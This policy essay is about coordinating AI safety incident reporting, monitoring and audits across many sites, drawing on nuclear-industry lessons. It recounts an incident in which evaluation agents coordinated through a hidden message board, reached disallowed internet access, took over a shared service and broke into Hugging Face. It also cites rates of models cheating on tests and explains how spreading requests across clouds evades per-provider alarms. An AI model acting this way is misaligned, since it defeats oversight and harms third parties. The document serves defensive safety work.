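**Screening users.** Trusted Access for Cyber is OpenAI's programme for security professionals who need a model to do work it would otherwise refuse, such as testing a network for weaknesses. Under the programme's terms, which also apply on Bedrock, OpenAI collects information about applicants and how they intend to use the model, and approves specific accounts and users. The programme matters more now that OpenAI offers its specialised GPT-6 Cyber model to eligible AWS customers. OpenAI can't catch every dishonest applicant, but central screening prevents someone it has rejected from applying to a less careful cloud provider instead.

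OpenAI has the right to suspend a member of the programme but does not receive the traffic that AWS stores, so it may have to rely on AWS, the customer or an outside complaint to learn of a problem. AWS has the traffic, but only from its own cloud, and it knows less about the model than OpenAI does. Suppose each of three clouds raises an alarm when an account makes ten suspicious requests in a month. An attacker who makes eight that month on each cloud triggers no alarm, although a system that monitored all three together would have raised one at the tenth request.

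Sharing warnings without sharing conversations could solve much of this. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing for customers whose prompts and answers OpenAI does not retain. The system looks for patterns across related requests and tells OpenAI what type of activity it found without revealing the content, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026). OpenAI designed this for its own customers, but cloud providers could send developers similar warnings. A developer would still need a way to recognise when accounts on different clouds belong to the same attacker, which is difficult if the attacker uses false names. It would also struggle to check a warning without seeing the conversation, because it would have to rely on the customer for details, which an honest customer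 can supply to clear up a false alarm but a malicious one has no reason to provide.

The written rights to cut off access are fairly clear, but AWS's page and OpenAI's terms set no time limit for one company to act on the other's warning. A developer that expects its own staff to pause a dangerous run within 30 minutes should seek a similar commitment from each cloud provider, with a phone number that someone answers at night. Otherwise, its stop authority is much weaker in the 21 partner regions than at the other four sites.

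### A real exception and its weak point

Anthropic's current arrangement for sensitive customers is an example of an approved exception. Eligible businesses may use the Fable models without having their data stored while Anthropic introduces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that will let them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Anthropic decides who is eligible and may withdraw permission, including for misuse. On Bedrock, the exception ends on 31 December 2026, after which AWS will store all of these customers' traffic for up to 30 days.

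The exception therefore has an organisation in charge and, on Bedrock at least, an end date. Its compensating measures are less convincing. Anthropic's filters still examine requests as they arrive, and its usage policy and enforcement systems still apply. But Anthropic requires storage for these models because filters that look at one request at a time can miss misuse spread over many, so the remaining measures do least against the misuse that storage was meant to catch. Limiting the exception to established businesses and their internal applications probably makes up for some of this, since such businesses are less likely to be attackers, but it helps less if an attacker steals an employee's password.

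AWS enforces the ordinary rule well. AWS's *Data retention* explains that each customer chooses how much storage and review to allow in each region, and a setting in one region does not carry over to another. Each model also has a minimum, and Bedrock refuses to run the model in any region where the customer's setting is lower. Without that minimum, the 21 regions could easily have 21 different levels of protection. A customer who forgets to change the setting in a region loses access to the model there, so the safeguard works even if nobody notices the mistake.

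A developer can't build such a check into every partner's cloud, and the clouds will keep using different filters and reviewers. But the developer can give them all a common test, which the military's anthrax laboratories lacked. Each month, the central safety function could send every cloud the same set of harmless requests designed to resemble an attack, some spread over several days, and count how many warnings come back and how long they take. If one cloud reports 45 of 50 and another reports 12, their protection is not equivalent, even if their contracts require it to be.

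## Moving safety information between sites

A shared plan starts to become outdated when staff at one site discover something that was unknown when the plan was written. Three flows of information keep it current. Sites send event reports to the central safety function, which sends warnings and rule changes to the sites. Sites also exchange information directly, as when the safety officer at one training campus asks a colleague at another whether a new model has behaved oddly there too.

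Direct exchange between safety officers is quick, and people often admit more to a colleague than they would put in a report. But it reaches only the people an officer thinks to contact. If an officer at the invented developer with 25 sites warns colleagues at four others, the officers at the remaining 20 don't get the warning. Officers should be free to talk to each other directly, but they should copy the central safety function on anything that could be a hazard at other sites.

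### Six steps from one site to the others

In the earlier example, detection happens when the engineer notices that the monitoring software skips any log file above a certain size. The engineer should then make a local record before repairing anything, because the repair may destroy the evidence. The record should include the time, the workload, the model version and what the engineer saw, with guesses about the cause kept separate. It should take no more than ten minutes to fill in, because busy people will put off a longer one.

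The site safety officer sends the record to the central safety function as an event report, and someone there screens it for significance. It is better to screen by how bad the event could have been and whether other sites have the same equipment, software or model, because screening by actual harm would discard every near miss. The log monitor event is significant on both counts, since an agent could hide almost anything in a file that nobody scans, and twenty other sites run the same monitor.

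The next step is to analyse why the flaw existed and why nobody caught it earlier, which can take weeks. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, allows 45 days after a serious event for a root-cause analysis and a plan of action, according to OpenAnesthesia's *sentinel events*. Other sites can't wait that long for a warning, so the centre should send them a short notice as soon as screening shows that an event matters. The notice should tell each site what to check and by when, and the centre should explain the causes later.

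The last step is for each site to prove that it acted. A reply of "done" shows only that somebody read the notice. To test the log monitor, each site could feed it an oversized file containing a harmless imitation of a violation, then send the resulting alert to the centre.

A site receives and applies a lesson only if all six steps work. If each step works nine times in ten, that happens only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). A second, equally reliable route that fails independently of the first would raise that to about 78%, which is a good reason to encourage direct exchange as well as formal reports.

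### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where FirstEnergy found a corroded reactor lid in 2002. The valve should have closed after releasing excess pressure. Instead, cooling water escaped through it and the pressure in the reactor fell. But the water level rose in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure, so the operators thought the reactor had too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling when the reactor needed more. Fortunately, the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators isolated the valve after about 20 minutes.

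Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, and the NRC both looked into the event. About five months later, a senior engineer at the company warned that operators needed more precise instructions. The President's Commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident found that this warning "fell between the cracks". It also found that relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and that the company had not told its customers. The company had enough cases to see a pattern that each owner could easily have missed by taking its own stuck valve for bad luck.

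On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, which was running at nearly full power. Its operators also saw the rising level and cut back the emergency cooling. They took more than two hours to isolate the valve, and about half the core melted.

The President's Commission concluded that the company could have prevented the accident by heeding the engineer's warning, issued 13 months earlier. This seems plausible, because the operators made the mistake that better instructions would have addressed. But it isn't certain, because they also had a misleading indicator for the valve and, as the Commission noted, inadequate emergency procedures.

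Detection, recording and much of the analysis had worked, but notice to other sites failed at both the manufacturer and the NRC, which had disregarded earlier warnings. NRC's *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21* records that in late 1979 the NRC investigated whether the manufacturer had broken the federal rule on reporting defects. *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* (Denton, 1980) notes that the NRC's chairman also asked about press reports that the company's internal analyses contained information that could have helped operators. A legal duty to report defects therefore already existed, but the most useful lesson was about how operators would misread a gauge, and people are less likely to recognise that as a defect than a broken valve.

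### INPO's event-sharing programme

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 in response to the Three Mile Island accident. It inspects their plants, checks their training and circulates lessons from events. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes the system for circulating these lessons, then called the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network.

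American stations submitted more than 2,000 entries a year, or about 30 to 40 each, typically within 50 days of the event. Without a centre, nearly 60 stations would each have had to read almost all of them, for a total of more than 100,000 readings a year. Instead, INPO's staff screened and coded about eight new entries per working day, analysed their significance, and wrote up those that could matter at other plants. The most important reports carried recommendations that every member had to evaluate and act on.

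INPO now sorts its reports into four levels, according to its part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Levels 1 and 2 contain recommendations that members must follow. Level 3 reports describe important events and their lessons, and Level 4 reports analyse trends. INPO's inspectors check at each plant whether its response to the binding recommendations has worked, which a written reply could not prove.

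A station has six business days to submit a first record of the most urgent events, about 30 days for the next group and 90 days for a complete record of ordinary ones. It shares its first record with other members when it sends it to INPO for screening. Sharing records this way is a good design for any organisation with many sites, because a screening mistake then delays the analysis without hiding the event.

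INPO gives two examples of the system working. One station found scoring in a cylinder of an emergency diesel generator, and others used its report to inspect their own generators before any failed. At another plant, inspectors following up an earlier recommendation found a transformer problem that would probably have led to a catastrophic failure.

INPO also reports that a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, and that most had none by 2007. This is a large improvement, but the companies also changed their training and maintenance in those years. Every American operator belonged to INPO, so there was no comparison group, and INPO was describing its own success.

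The system failed at Davis-Besse even though the information had reached the plant. The NRC had warned operators in 1988 about the kind of acid corrosion that later ate through the reactor's lid. In 2002, INPO issued a report recommending, among other things, that stations discuss the case with every manager and supervisor and resolve unusual readings they could not readily explain. According to INPO, every American station carried out the recommendations, and its inspectors reviewed each station's work.

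### Who knew what before the Hugging Face break-in

People at OpenAI in 2026 also had relevant information well before the damage occurred. The table traces that information from first sighting to publication and draws mainly on OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Who learned something | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of disallowed internet access | OpenAI's account mentions no wider warning |
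| 27 June | Responders linked a security alert to agents using a message board during a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of a shared software service | They repaired it and told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw |
| 7 July | No new information | The evaluations resumed |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI yet knew of the intrusion | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face |
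| 16–17 July | Hugging Face published news of an attack | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Responders traced a new alert and found stolen Hugging Face credentials | They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies matched their evidence |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI disclosed its models' role |

One team saw the disallowed access in May, 46 days before the first intrusion. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. They were harder to recognise at the time than they are now, because an alert about network scanning looks fairly normal during a test of hacking ability. But two separate groups saw the message board a month apart, and someone who knew about both sightings would have had much more reason to worry than either group did.

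In early July the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' messages were "not apparent to leaders" responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. JFrog, an outside company, heard about the flaw in its software the day after responders discovered the takeover. Security staff have long had a routine for reporting software flaws to the software's makers, but they probably had no equally obvious person to tell that agents were leaving each other notes. OpenAI at first understood the break-in "primarily as a security issue" and only later as a problem with its models' behaviour, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

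It is still unclear why the May sighting went no further. The outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers events from 26 June. OpenAI's own report contains essentially nothing about its employees' reasoning, as Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. This gap is serious because OpenAI needs better screening if the team reported the sighting and someone dismissed it, but needs to find out what discouraged the team if they never reported it.

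Between 16 and 20 July, Hugging Face and OpenAI each had information about the same attack but had not connected it. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face knew it had suffered an unusually automated attack and went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI had the records of its agents' activity but did not connect them with the attack. By the time OpenAI sent over the credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. Once both companies knew they had details to compare, the comparison took less than a day.

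The nuclear deadlines would have been too slow for part of this sequence. If OpenAI's responders had followed INPO's limit for urgent events after finding the takeover on Sunday 5 July, their report would not have been due until Monday 13 July, the last day of the intrusion. The same limit would have been fast enough for the sighting in May.

Delay also causes a problem at an AI developer that it didn't cause at a nuclear plant. A model can learn to repeat an event that goes unreported during training, whereas a stuck valve at one plant doesn't make valves elsewhere more likely to stick. While the message board existed, OpenAI was training the research model that did most of the damage, and it later found that training had reinforced unauthorised communication between agents.

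### The escalation protocol

In August, OpenAI announced that it would add a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will list which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level of severity requires. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, and getting past another company's security controls.

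OpenAI's promised process will cover problems that employees notice as well as alerts from automatic monitors. The company also promised to name the teams that must take part in each response, since one event may need specialists in alignment, safety, security and the later stages of training. Its promised rules will specify who may stop and restart work, isolate systems and notify affected parties.

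These triggers would have applied to both the May sighting and the June alert. On-call staff would have had less room to decide alone that a message board was tolerable, because coordination between agents would have required escalation even if it had done no harm yet. If staff use the protocol, it should therefore correct the main weakness in screening. OpenAI was still developing the triggers when it described them, and people will have to recognise new behaviours that the triggers don't cover.

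OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, although OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. An alert that pages several teams at once is less likely to be overlooked, and the 30-minute rule limits how long they may debate it.

The announced protocol deals mostly with reporting to the people in charge. A central safety function would also need to notify every other site that runs the same model or shares the same service, and collect proof that each one had acted. In July, it could have used such a notice to ask every research cluster whether its agents were using shared storage to leave messages. Searching for this would have taken staff much less effort than investigating the break-in did.

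### Will people report?

People who expect punishment for a mistake have a strong reason to keep quiet about it. *Prevalence of Adverse Events*, from the American patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, cites American and Chinese studies in which nurses believed that others would hold mistakes against them. Other reasons it lists for not reporting are fear of lawsuits, reluctance to tell on a colleague, and the belief that reporting changes nothing or that an event without much harm is not worth reporting. An engineer who saw an agent reach a forbidden website but do nothing harmful there might well decide not to report it for that last reason.

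Protected reporting is the usual way to encourage people to disclose mistakes. In American aviation, NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A developer could similarly promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake they report promptly, while keeping the right to punish sabotage or concealment. It should also tell each person what their report led to, because protection won't persuade someone who thinks reporting is pointless.

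Protection makes honest reports more likely, but it is hard to show how many accidents it prevents. A rise in reports may mean that people trust the system more or that the work has become more dangerous. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data* (2015) warns that most of the serious events in its records were reported voluntarily and are a small proportion of those that occur, so the records don't reliably show how often such events happen. A developer that rewarded sites for having few reports would encourage them to report less.

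There is also a risk of protecting the wrong people. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that describing the agents as "rogue" distracts investigators from the test environment and management's decisions. This is a fair criticism of any report that covers only the model's behaviour. An event report should record who approved the agents' access and who decided to continue, even if the company promises not to punish the engineer who raised the alarm.

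Legal exposure makes such candour harder. By November, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were examining the Hugging Face break-in, and a cautious lawyer might advise staff to write down as little as possible. INPO's members reduce this legal risk by keeping its reports confidential and avoiding their use in lawsuits. That arrangement is easier to defend in the nuclear industry, where the NRC inspects plants itself and receives some of INPO's data. The United States has no comparable regulator for AI models, so the same confidentiality would leave outsiders knowing much less about AI developers than about nuclear plants.

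### Too many reports

A system that makes reporting easy and safe can produce more reports than anyone can read. OpenAI and Anthropic were together investigating tens of thousands of security incidents by early autumn, according to an Axios report cited in Mowshowitz's *What Also Happened*. If there were 20,000 incidents and each took half an hour to review, one full-time employee would need 10,000 hours, or more than five years, to review them all.

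Ordinary tests already produce many possible warning signs. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Mowshowitz reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Claude Mythos Preview attempted to cheat in 7.8% of its tests and OpenAI's Sol in 12.6%. At those rates, 100,000 test runs would contain roughly 8,000 to 13,000 attempts. Most would probably be harmless shortcuts, but a few might be early versions of a break-in.

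Severity triggers let staff deal with the few urgent reports without ignoring the rest. Suppose the triggers send 1% of 20,000 reports, or 200, to a person on the same day. Software could group the other 19,800 by model, task and type of behaviour, so that a reviewer reads one or two from each group instead of hundreds of near copies. The central safety function should also read a random sample of those 19,800. If a sample of 400 contains two reports that deserved urgent attention, there are probably about 100 among the 19,800, and the triggers need revising.

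Grouping also helps the centre judge severity. Each of the nine stuck valves might have received a low score on its own, and so might each sighting of a message board at OpenAI. The centre should raise the severity of an event when a second site reports the same thing, even if neither site suffered damage.

### Secrecy and who receives the warning

An event report that fully describes how an agent escaped from its test environment could help an attacker, and possibly another agent that finds the report in the company's files. Event reports may also reveal unreleased models, customers' names or weaknesses that engineers have not yet fixed.

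The developer can write two versions of a fault report. The full version would go to a short list of people the company has approved to see it because they have to analyse or repair the fault. It would be stored on a system that research agents cannot access. Every site safety officer would get a shorter notice naming the affected models or software, the warning signs, the check to carry out and the deadline. The notice is usually enough for the recipient at a partner's cloud region, who may work for a competitor.

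INPO's members similarly share events freely through a secure website but keep a plant's inspection results, individual employees' performance and power-market data private. INPO aims to give all its event reports to WANO, the operators' worldwide association, but according to NRC's report, increasingly complex American export controls have curtailed this in recent years. AI developers with sites in several countries should find out which warnings they can legally send abroad before they need to send one urgently.

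Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded from the break-in that no company working in secret would solve AI safety alone, and he called for solving it in the open (quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*). Hugging Face's business depends on openness, but the events of July support at least part of his argument, since neither company could explain the attack from its own records. However, the companies only had to compare their records to solve the problem, not publish them. Similarly, OpenAI's private warning to JFrog let JFrog prepare repairs to its software before attackers learned of the flaw.

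### Exchange between developers

Anthropic also had incidents in test environments in 2026, including unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during a British government test. Much less has been published about them than about the Hugging Face break-in, so it is difficult to tell how similar the causes were. But two leading developers disclosed in the same month that models had acted without permission during tests, and the British institute found at least some cheating by every model it tested, whichever company made it. Developers can therefore probably learn a good deal from one another's near misses.

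Competition discourages AI companies from sharing safety information. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised OpenAI in July for publishing an account of problems with an internal model, and remarked on the many "counter-incentives" to doing so. A company that reports more incidents than its rivals may look less safe when it is only more honest. Its reports may also reveal how capable its next model is.

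The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement in March 2025 for sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities. Unlike the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the Forum does not inspect members' sites to see whether they acted on a warning. INPO also forbids members to use what they learn for commercial advantage. Its authority comes from the chief executives of the companies it inspects. A suspended member would have trouble obtaining insurance, although by 2007 INPO had never needed to suspend one.

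An AI equivalent would be affordable. INPO's budget, which also pays for inspections and training, is about $110 million a year, or a little over two days of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026. Persuading developers to accept it would be harder. Nuclear operators in 1979 had just watched one company's accident damage the reputation of all of them, and most did not compete with each other for customers. AI developers compete directly, so although a rival's accident could bring new rules for everyone, it might just as easily win them business.

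Developers also have to warn organisations outside the industry. On 25 September, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties, including governments, universities and public agencies, about potentially harmful activity by its models during training and evaluations, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. OpenAI began with cases in which models may have bypassed security controls or disrupted a service, or had otherwise harmed a website. It generally withholds recipients' names where necessary to protect them and lets them decide whether to go public.

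That is a sensible courtesy to a victim that has not yet fixed a weakness, but it can leave other organisations unaware of a danger they share. OpenAI partly makes up for this by publishing anonymous summaries of the types of activity it found. Those summaries would be more useful if they included dates and the kind of system affected, so that a university could tell whether to search its own records.

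### Legal deadlines

The laws and code described earlier also set time limits for reporting serious incidents to public authorities.

| Rules | Time limit | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers a critical safety incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer learns of a safety incident or has good reason to believe one occurred |
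| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |

OpenAI found evidence of its models' involvement on 20 July and disclosed it the next day, so a company that told the authorities as quickly would meet all these limits. It is less certain that every such event counts as a reportable incident. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but not if this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. The July evaluation was designed to measure hacking ability, so lawyers could dispute whether the exception applies.

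California also requires the largest developers to give certain safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, and forbids retaliation against them for reporting a serious danger. This could have helped an employee who believed managers were ignoring the message board, but an employee who saw the board and did not think it was important would have had little reason to report it.

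None of these deadlines would clearly have required a report about what the team saw in late May, because no serious harm had yet occurred and nobody had assessed the danger. The common plan therefore needs its own, much shorter deadlines for near misses. A developer could require site safety officers to share a first record with the centre and the other sites within 24 hours, or within one hour if an agent has crossed a boundary and may still be running.

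## Enforcing the same rules at every site

A common plan can require every site to report a near miss within 24 hours, but eventually a site will miss the deadline. Enforcement should be consistent, so that a late report, or any other finding, leads to the same consequence at every site.

Consistent enforcement is different from coverage, which measures only how many sites or workloads a control reaches. A developer could run the same agent monitor at all its sites and still enforce its rules inconsistently, if one safety officer stops every workload that triggers the monitor and another only emails the researcher. A developer could also enforce its rules the same way at four sites and never check the other 21.

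Deciding whether two findings are the same takes some judgement. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013) examined how consistently the NRC's four regional offices oversee reactors. NRC officials told GAO about two plants where similar faults had disabled pumps that supply cooling water. The NRC put one fault in its lowest risk grade and the other a grade higher, because the faults affected the safety of the two plants differently. This was consistent enforcement because each grade reflected the risk. Similarly, an agent's unplanned internet access warrants a stronger response on a cluster that holds unreleased weights than in a test environment with nothing worth stealing.

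### The weakest of 25 sites

If each of the invented developer's 25 sites has a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year, independently of the others, the chance that all 25 get through the year without one is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. The company therefore has about a 40% chance of at least one serious failure, even though the risk looks small to each site manager.

If the risk of failure at one site rises to 20% while the other 24 stay at 2%, the average rises only from 2% to 2.7%, which a board might not notice, but the chance of at least one failure rises from 40% to 51%. The company can bring that chance back to 40% by repairing the weak site. Otherwise, it would have to cut the risk at each of the other 24 sites from 2% to about 1.2%, which would probably cost far more.

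A weak site matters even more against an intelligent adversary. If defences stop 99% of attacks at 24 sites and 80% at the last, the average is above 98%, but a thief or an agent that finds the last site succeeds one time in five. The calculation also leaves out failures that strike several sites together, and it treats all failures as equally bad. Poorly kept logs are more dangerous at a training campus than in a partner region, so a developer should look for the site with the worst combination of likely failure and possible harm.

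### Choosing which sites to audit

An inspector can't visit every site every month, so companies usually audit a sample. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), a worldwide association of the bodies that approve certifiers, set minimum sample sizes for certifying one management system across many sites in its mandatory document MD 1 (IAF, 2023). The first audit must cover at least the square root of the number of sites. Each yearly surveillance audit must cover at least 0.6 times the square root. The minimum for renewal is the full square root, or 0.8 times it if the system has worked well. Auditors round every result up, and they examine the central function at the first audit, at renewal and at least once a year.

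These figures are from the June 2023 text. IAF issued a newer edition that October, and Global Accreditation Cooperation replaced IAF on 1 January 2026, so a company planning an audit should check the figures with its certifier.

For 25 sites, the formula gives five visits at first, three in a surveillance year and four at renewal. If the auditor chose the first five sites at random, there would be a 20% chance of including the single evaluation cluster and a 38% chance of choosing only partner regions. With only partner regions, the auditor would certify an AI developer without seeing any site where it trains models, tests them or lets agents change its code.

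IAF's rules prevent this by allowing sampling only among sites that do very similar work. Where the work differs, auditors visit every site at the first audit and at renewal, and 30% of them in each surveillance year. A company with both kinds of site combines the two methods. For the invented developer, the rules require auditors to visit at least the following numbers of sites, in addition to the central function.

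| Group | Sites | First audit | Each surveillance year | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner regions | 21 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Campuses, evaluation cluster and coding environment | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 25 | 9 | 5 | 8 |

The second surveillance audit normally covers different sites from the first, so the auditor would see all four unusual sites again within two years. The coding environment counts as a site even though it exists only in software, because IAF recognises virtual sites.

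At least a quarter of the sites in each sample must be chosen at random, because managers could learn to predict a sample chosen entirely by the auditor. The auditor chooses the rest to make the sample as varied as possible, considering factors such as earlier audit results, complaints and recent changes. This avoids wasting visits on nearly identical sites, as a purely random sample would.

Even a well-designed sample finds widespread faults much more reliably than isolated ones. If five of the 21 partner regions have switched off their request filters, a random sample of five has a 79% chance of including at least one of them. If only one region has, the chance is 24%. The square-root rule also samples a smaller share of sites as their number grows. In IAF's own example, auditors visit 42 of 1,700 local branches. The rule is a compromise between confidence and cost, and it is a poor way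 to find the weakest site unless the company already suspects which one it is.

Under IAF's rules, if an auditor finds a fault at one site, the company has to investigate whether other sites share it. If they do, the company makes corrections at the centre and at each affected site, and the auditor takes larger or more frequent samples until satisfied. A major fault at any site blocks the certificate for all of them, and the company can't get around this by dropping that site from the list.

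This gives every site manager a reason to care about the others, but it may also make auditors reluctant to call a fault major. Companies normally choose and pay their certifiers, as the industrial plants in Gujarat did before the experiment with pollution audits. A developer could reduce the problem by having its central safety function repeat some of the certifier's checks.

### What an AI certificate covers

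ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the system a company uses to manage its AI work. Anthropic holds a certificate for it from the certifier Schellman. Anthropic's public list of certifications gives only the standard's name and refers readers to an online portal for compliance documents, so it is unclear from the list whether the certificate covers training campuses and research clusters or only the offices that run its commercial products.

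If the certificate covers several sites under IAF's rules, it should show which ones, since the rules require it to list every site's name and address. If a site does only part of the certified work, the certificate must also specify which part. A customer or regulator with a copy should check these details before concluding anything about where Anthropic trains its models.

Partner regions are harder to include. IAF requires a legal or contractual link between each site and the central function, which must be able to audit the site and order corrections. A developer that cannot enter its cloud partner's accounts may not have those rights. Without them, it would have to leave out the partner's regions and rely on the partner's own certificates, which might cover entirely different hazards.

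A certificate is evidence about a company's management system, but it shows little about how well any particular sandbox would contain a model. An auditor can confirm that the company tests its isolation every week and fixes the problems it finds. Few certifiers have the technical expertise to judge whether those tests are hard enough for the company's newest model.

### Four regions with one rulebook

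The NRC's four regional offices apply the same federal rules, and their inspectors work from the same manuals. GAO compared the findings that inspectors in each region recorded from 2000 to 2012. A finding is a shortcoming that inspectors judge to be more than minor. The table separates findings of very low risk, which the plant must correct but which bring little extra scrutiny, from the roughly 2% that were more serious.

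| NRC region | Reactors | Low-risk findings per reactor | Low-risk findings per 1,000 inspection hours | Serious findings per reactor | Reactors in multi-plant fleets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (Northeast) | 26 | 96.8 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 62% |
| II (Southeast) | 33 | 57.1 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 94% |
| III (Midwest) | 24 | 131.2 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 71% |
| IV (West) | 21 | 153.6 | 8.1 | 2.2 | 24% |

Western inspectors recorded 2.7 times as many low-risk findings per reactor as southeastern inspectors did. Either western plants were in worse shape or western inspectors were stricter, and the numbers alone aren't enough to tell which.

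NRC officials offered several innocent explanations for why western inspectors reported more findings than southeastern inspectors, and GAO checked these against the agency's data. Differences in inspection hours don't fully explain the gap, because western inspectors also reported 2.3 times as many findings per hour. (GAO's own ratio is more than 3.5 because it divides by the number of reactors a second time.) The extra scrutiny given to reactors under increased oversight is an unlikely explanation, because the Southeast had more of these reactors than the West in 36 of the 48 quarters GAO reviewed. Older reactors might have more faults, but that would raise the Southeast's count, since its reactors were about five years older on average.

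Fleet ownership may partly explain the regional differences in findings per reactor. Companies with several plants often correct a fault at all of them after an inspector finds it at one, and nearly all southeastern reactors belonged to such fleets, compared with about a quarter in the West. This explanation would be encouraging for anyone coordinating safety across sites. But the Midwest had a larger share of fleet reactors than the Northeast and still had more findings per reactor, so fleets cannot explain all of the differences. NRC officials also suggested that maintenance differed between plants, but GAO could not test this because the data were not readily available.

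The remaining possible explanation was that inspectors used their judgement differently. Some NRC staff, including resident inspectors in the West, told GAO that their region pursued small findings more aggressively. Supervisors disagreed about what counted as more than minor, and a region could merge several problems into one finding or record them separately. GAO did not establish how much of the gap these differences explained, and criticised the NRC for never doing a full analysis itself.

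If a plant had four small findings in a year with the same underlying weakness, such as poor problem-solving, and the NRC was concerned about its progress, the NRC could declare a broader issue that required extra work to close. Between 2001 and 2012, it did so at 94% of midwestern plants and 39% of southeastern ones. A company with a plant in each region could reasonably wonder whether both were held to the same standard.

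The regions differed less on serious findings. Three recorded between 1.9 and 2.2 per reactor, and the Midwest's higher figure came from a single category of violation. NRC officials attributed the smaller differences to headquarters review, because headquarters staff join the regional meetings on serious findings and the agency's head of enforcement must approve any enforcement action. This is plausible, but serious faults are also easier to recognise, so the regions would probably agree to some extent without headquarters.

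### What the NRC changed

The NRC already knew about the differences. In 2009 its regions had begun sharing inspectors, sending supervisors to one another's offices, and holding quarterly video meetings, and a joint team later compared inspection reports from all four regions. The team issued no formal report, and its sample was too small to support conclusions about the whole agency. A follow-up review in 2012 made 25 recommendations about one type of inspection. The regions then chose no review topic for 2013, partly because extra inspections after the Fukushima accident had taken up their time. Agencies can easily postpone comparing inspectors' judgements because skipping a year causes no visible problem.

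In its formal reply to GAO, NRC (2013) defended its oversight as reliable but agreed to analyse the causes. It gave staff from headquarters and all four regions the same written cases and asked them to identify and grade the faults. This is a much better test of consistency than counting findings, because everyone judges the same cases.

The NRC's *Improving Our Aim for Consistent Reactor Oversight* (2015) reported that the regions applied some of the guidance differently. The guidance on very minor issues was unclear, and training might vary between regions, but inspectors' experience appeared unrelated to the differences. The agency's yearly reviews had covered only its handling of significant issues, so the inconsistency lasted longer than it might have. Managers considered clearer procedures, standard training and broader yearly reviews, and GAO marked its recommendation as implemented.

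A bigger change came with a reorganisation that began around July 2026. The heads of the four regions now report to a new Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector. According to the NRC, they still make routine oversight decisions, but higher-level ones go to the chief inspector for consistency. An official told the American Nuclear Society that the change would make inspections more consistent across the regions (*NRC reorganization update*, 2026).

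It is too early to know. Nuclear News' *NRC reviews first 100 days after reorganization* (2026) reports that the agency held its first public review of the reorganisation in October, after roughly 100 days. The results will also be hard to interpret. The NRC has cut its routine inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, and inspectors with fewer hours will probably make fewer findings in every region. The gaps between regions could therefore narrow even if judgement did not improve. Repeating the exercise with identical written cases would avoid this problem.

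### Getting officers to judge alike

An AI developer with seven or eight site safety officers can run such an exercise in an afternoon. The central safety function writes 20 short cases, each officer grades them alone, and the officers then discuss the cases they graded differently. Most of the cases should be borderline, since the NRC's regions disagreed mainly about small findings. Good examples would be an agent that tries and fails to reach a forbidden website, and a group of agents that leave notes for one another in shared storage. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw behavior very similar to the second example and decided that the evaluation could continue.

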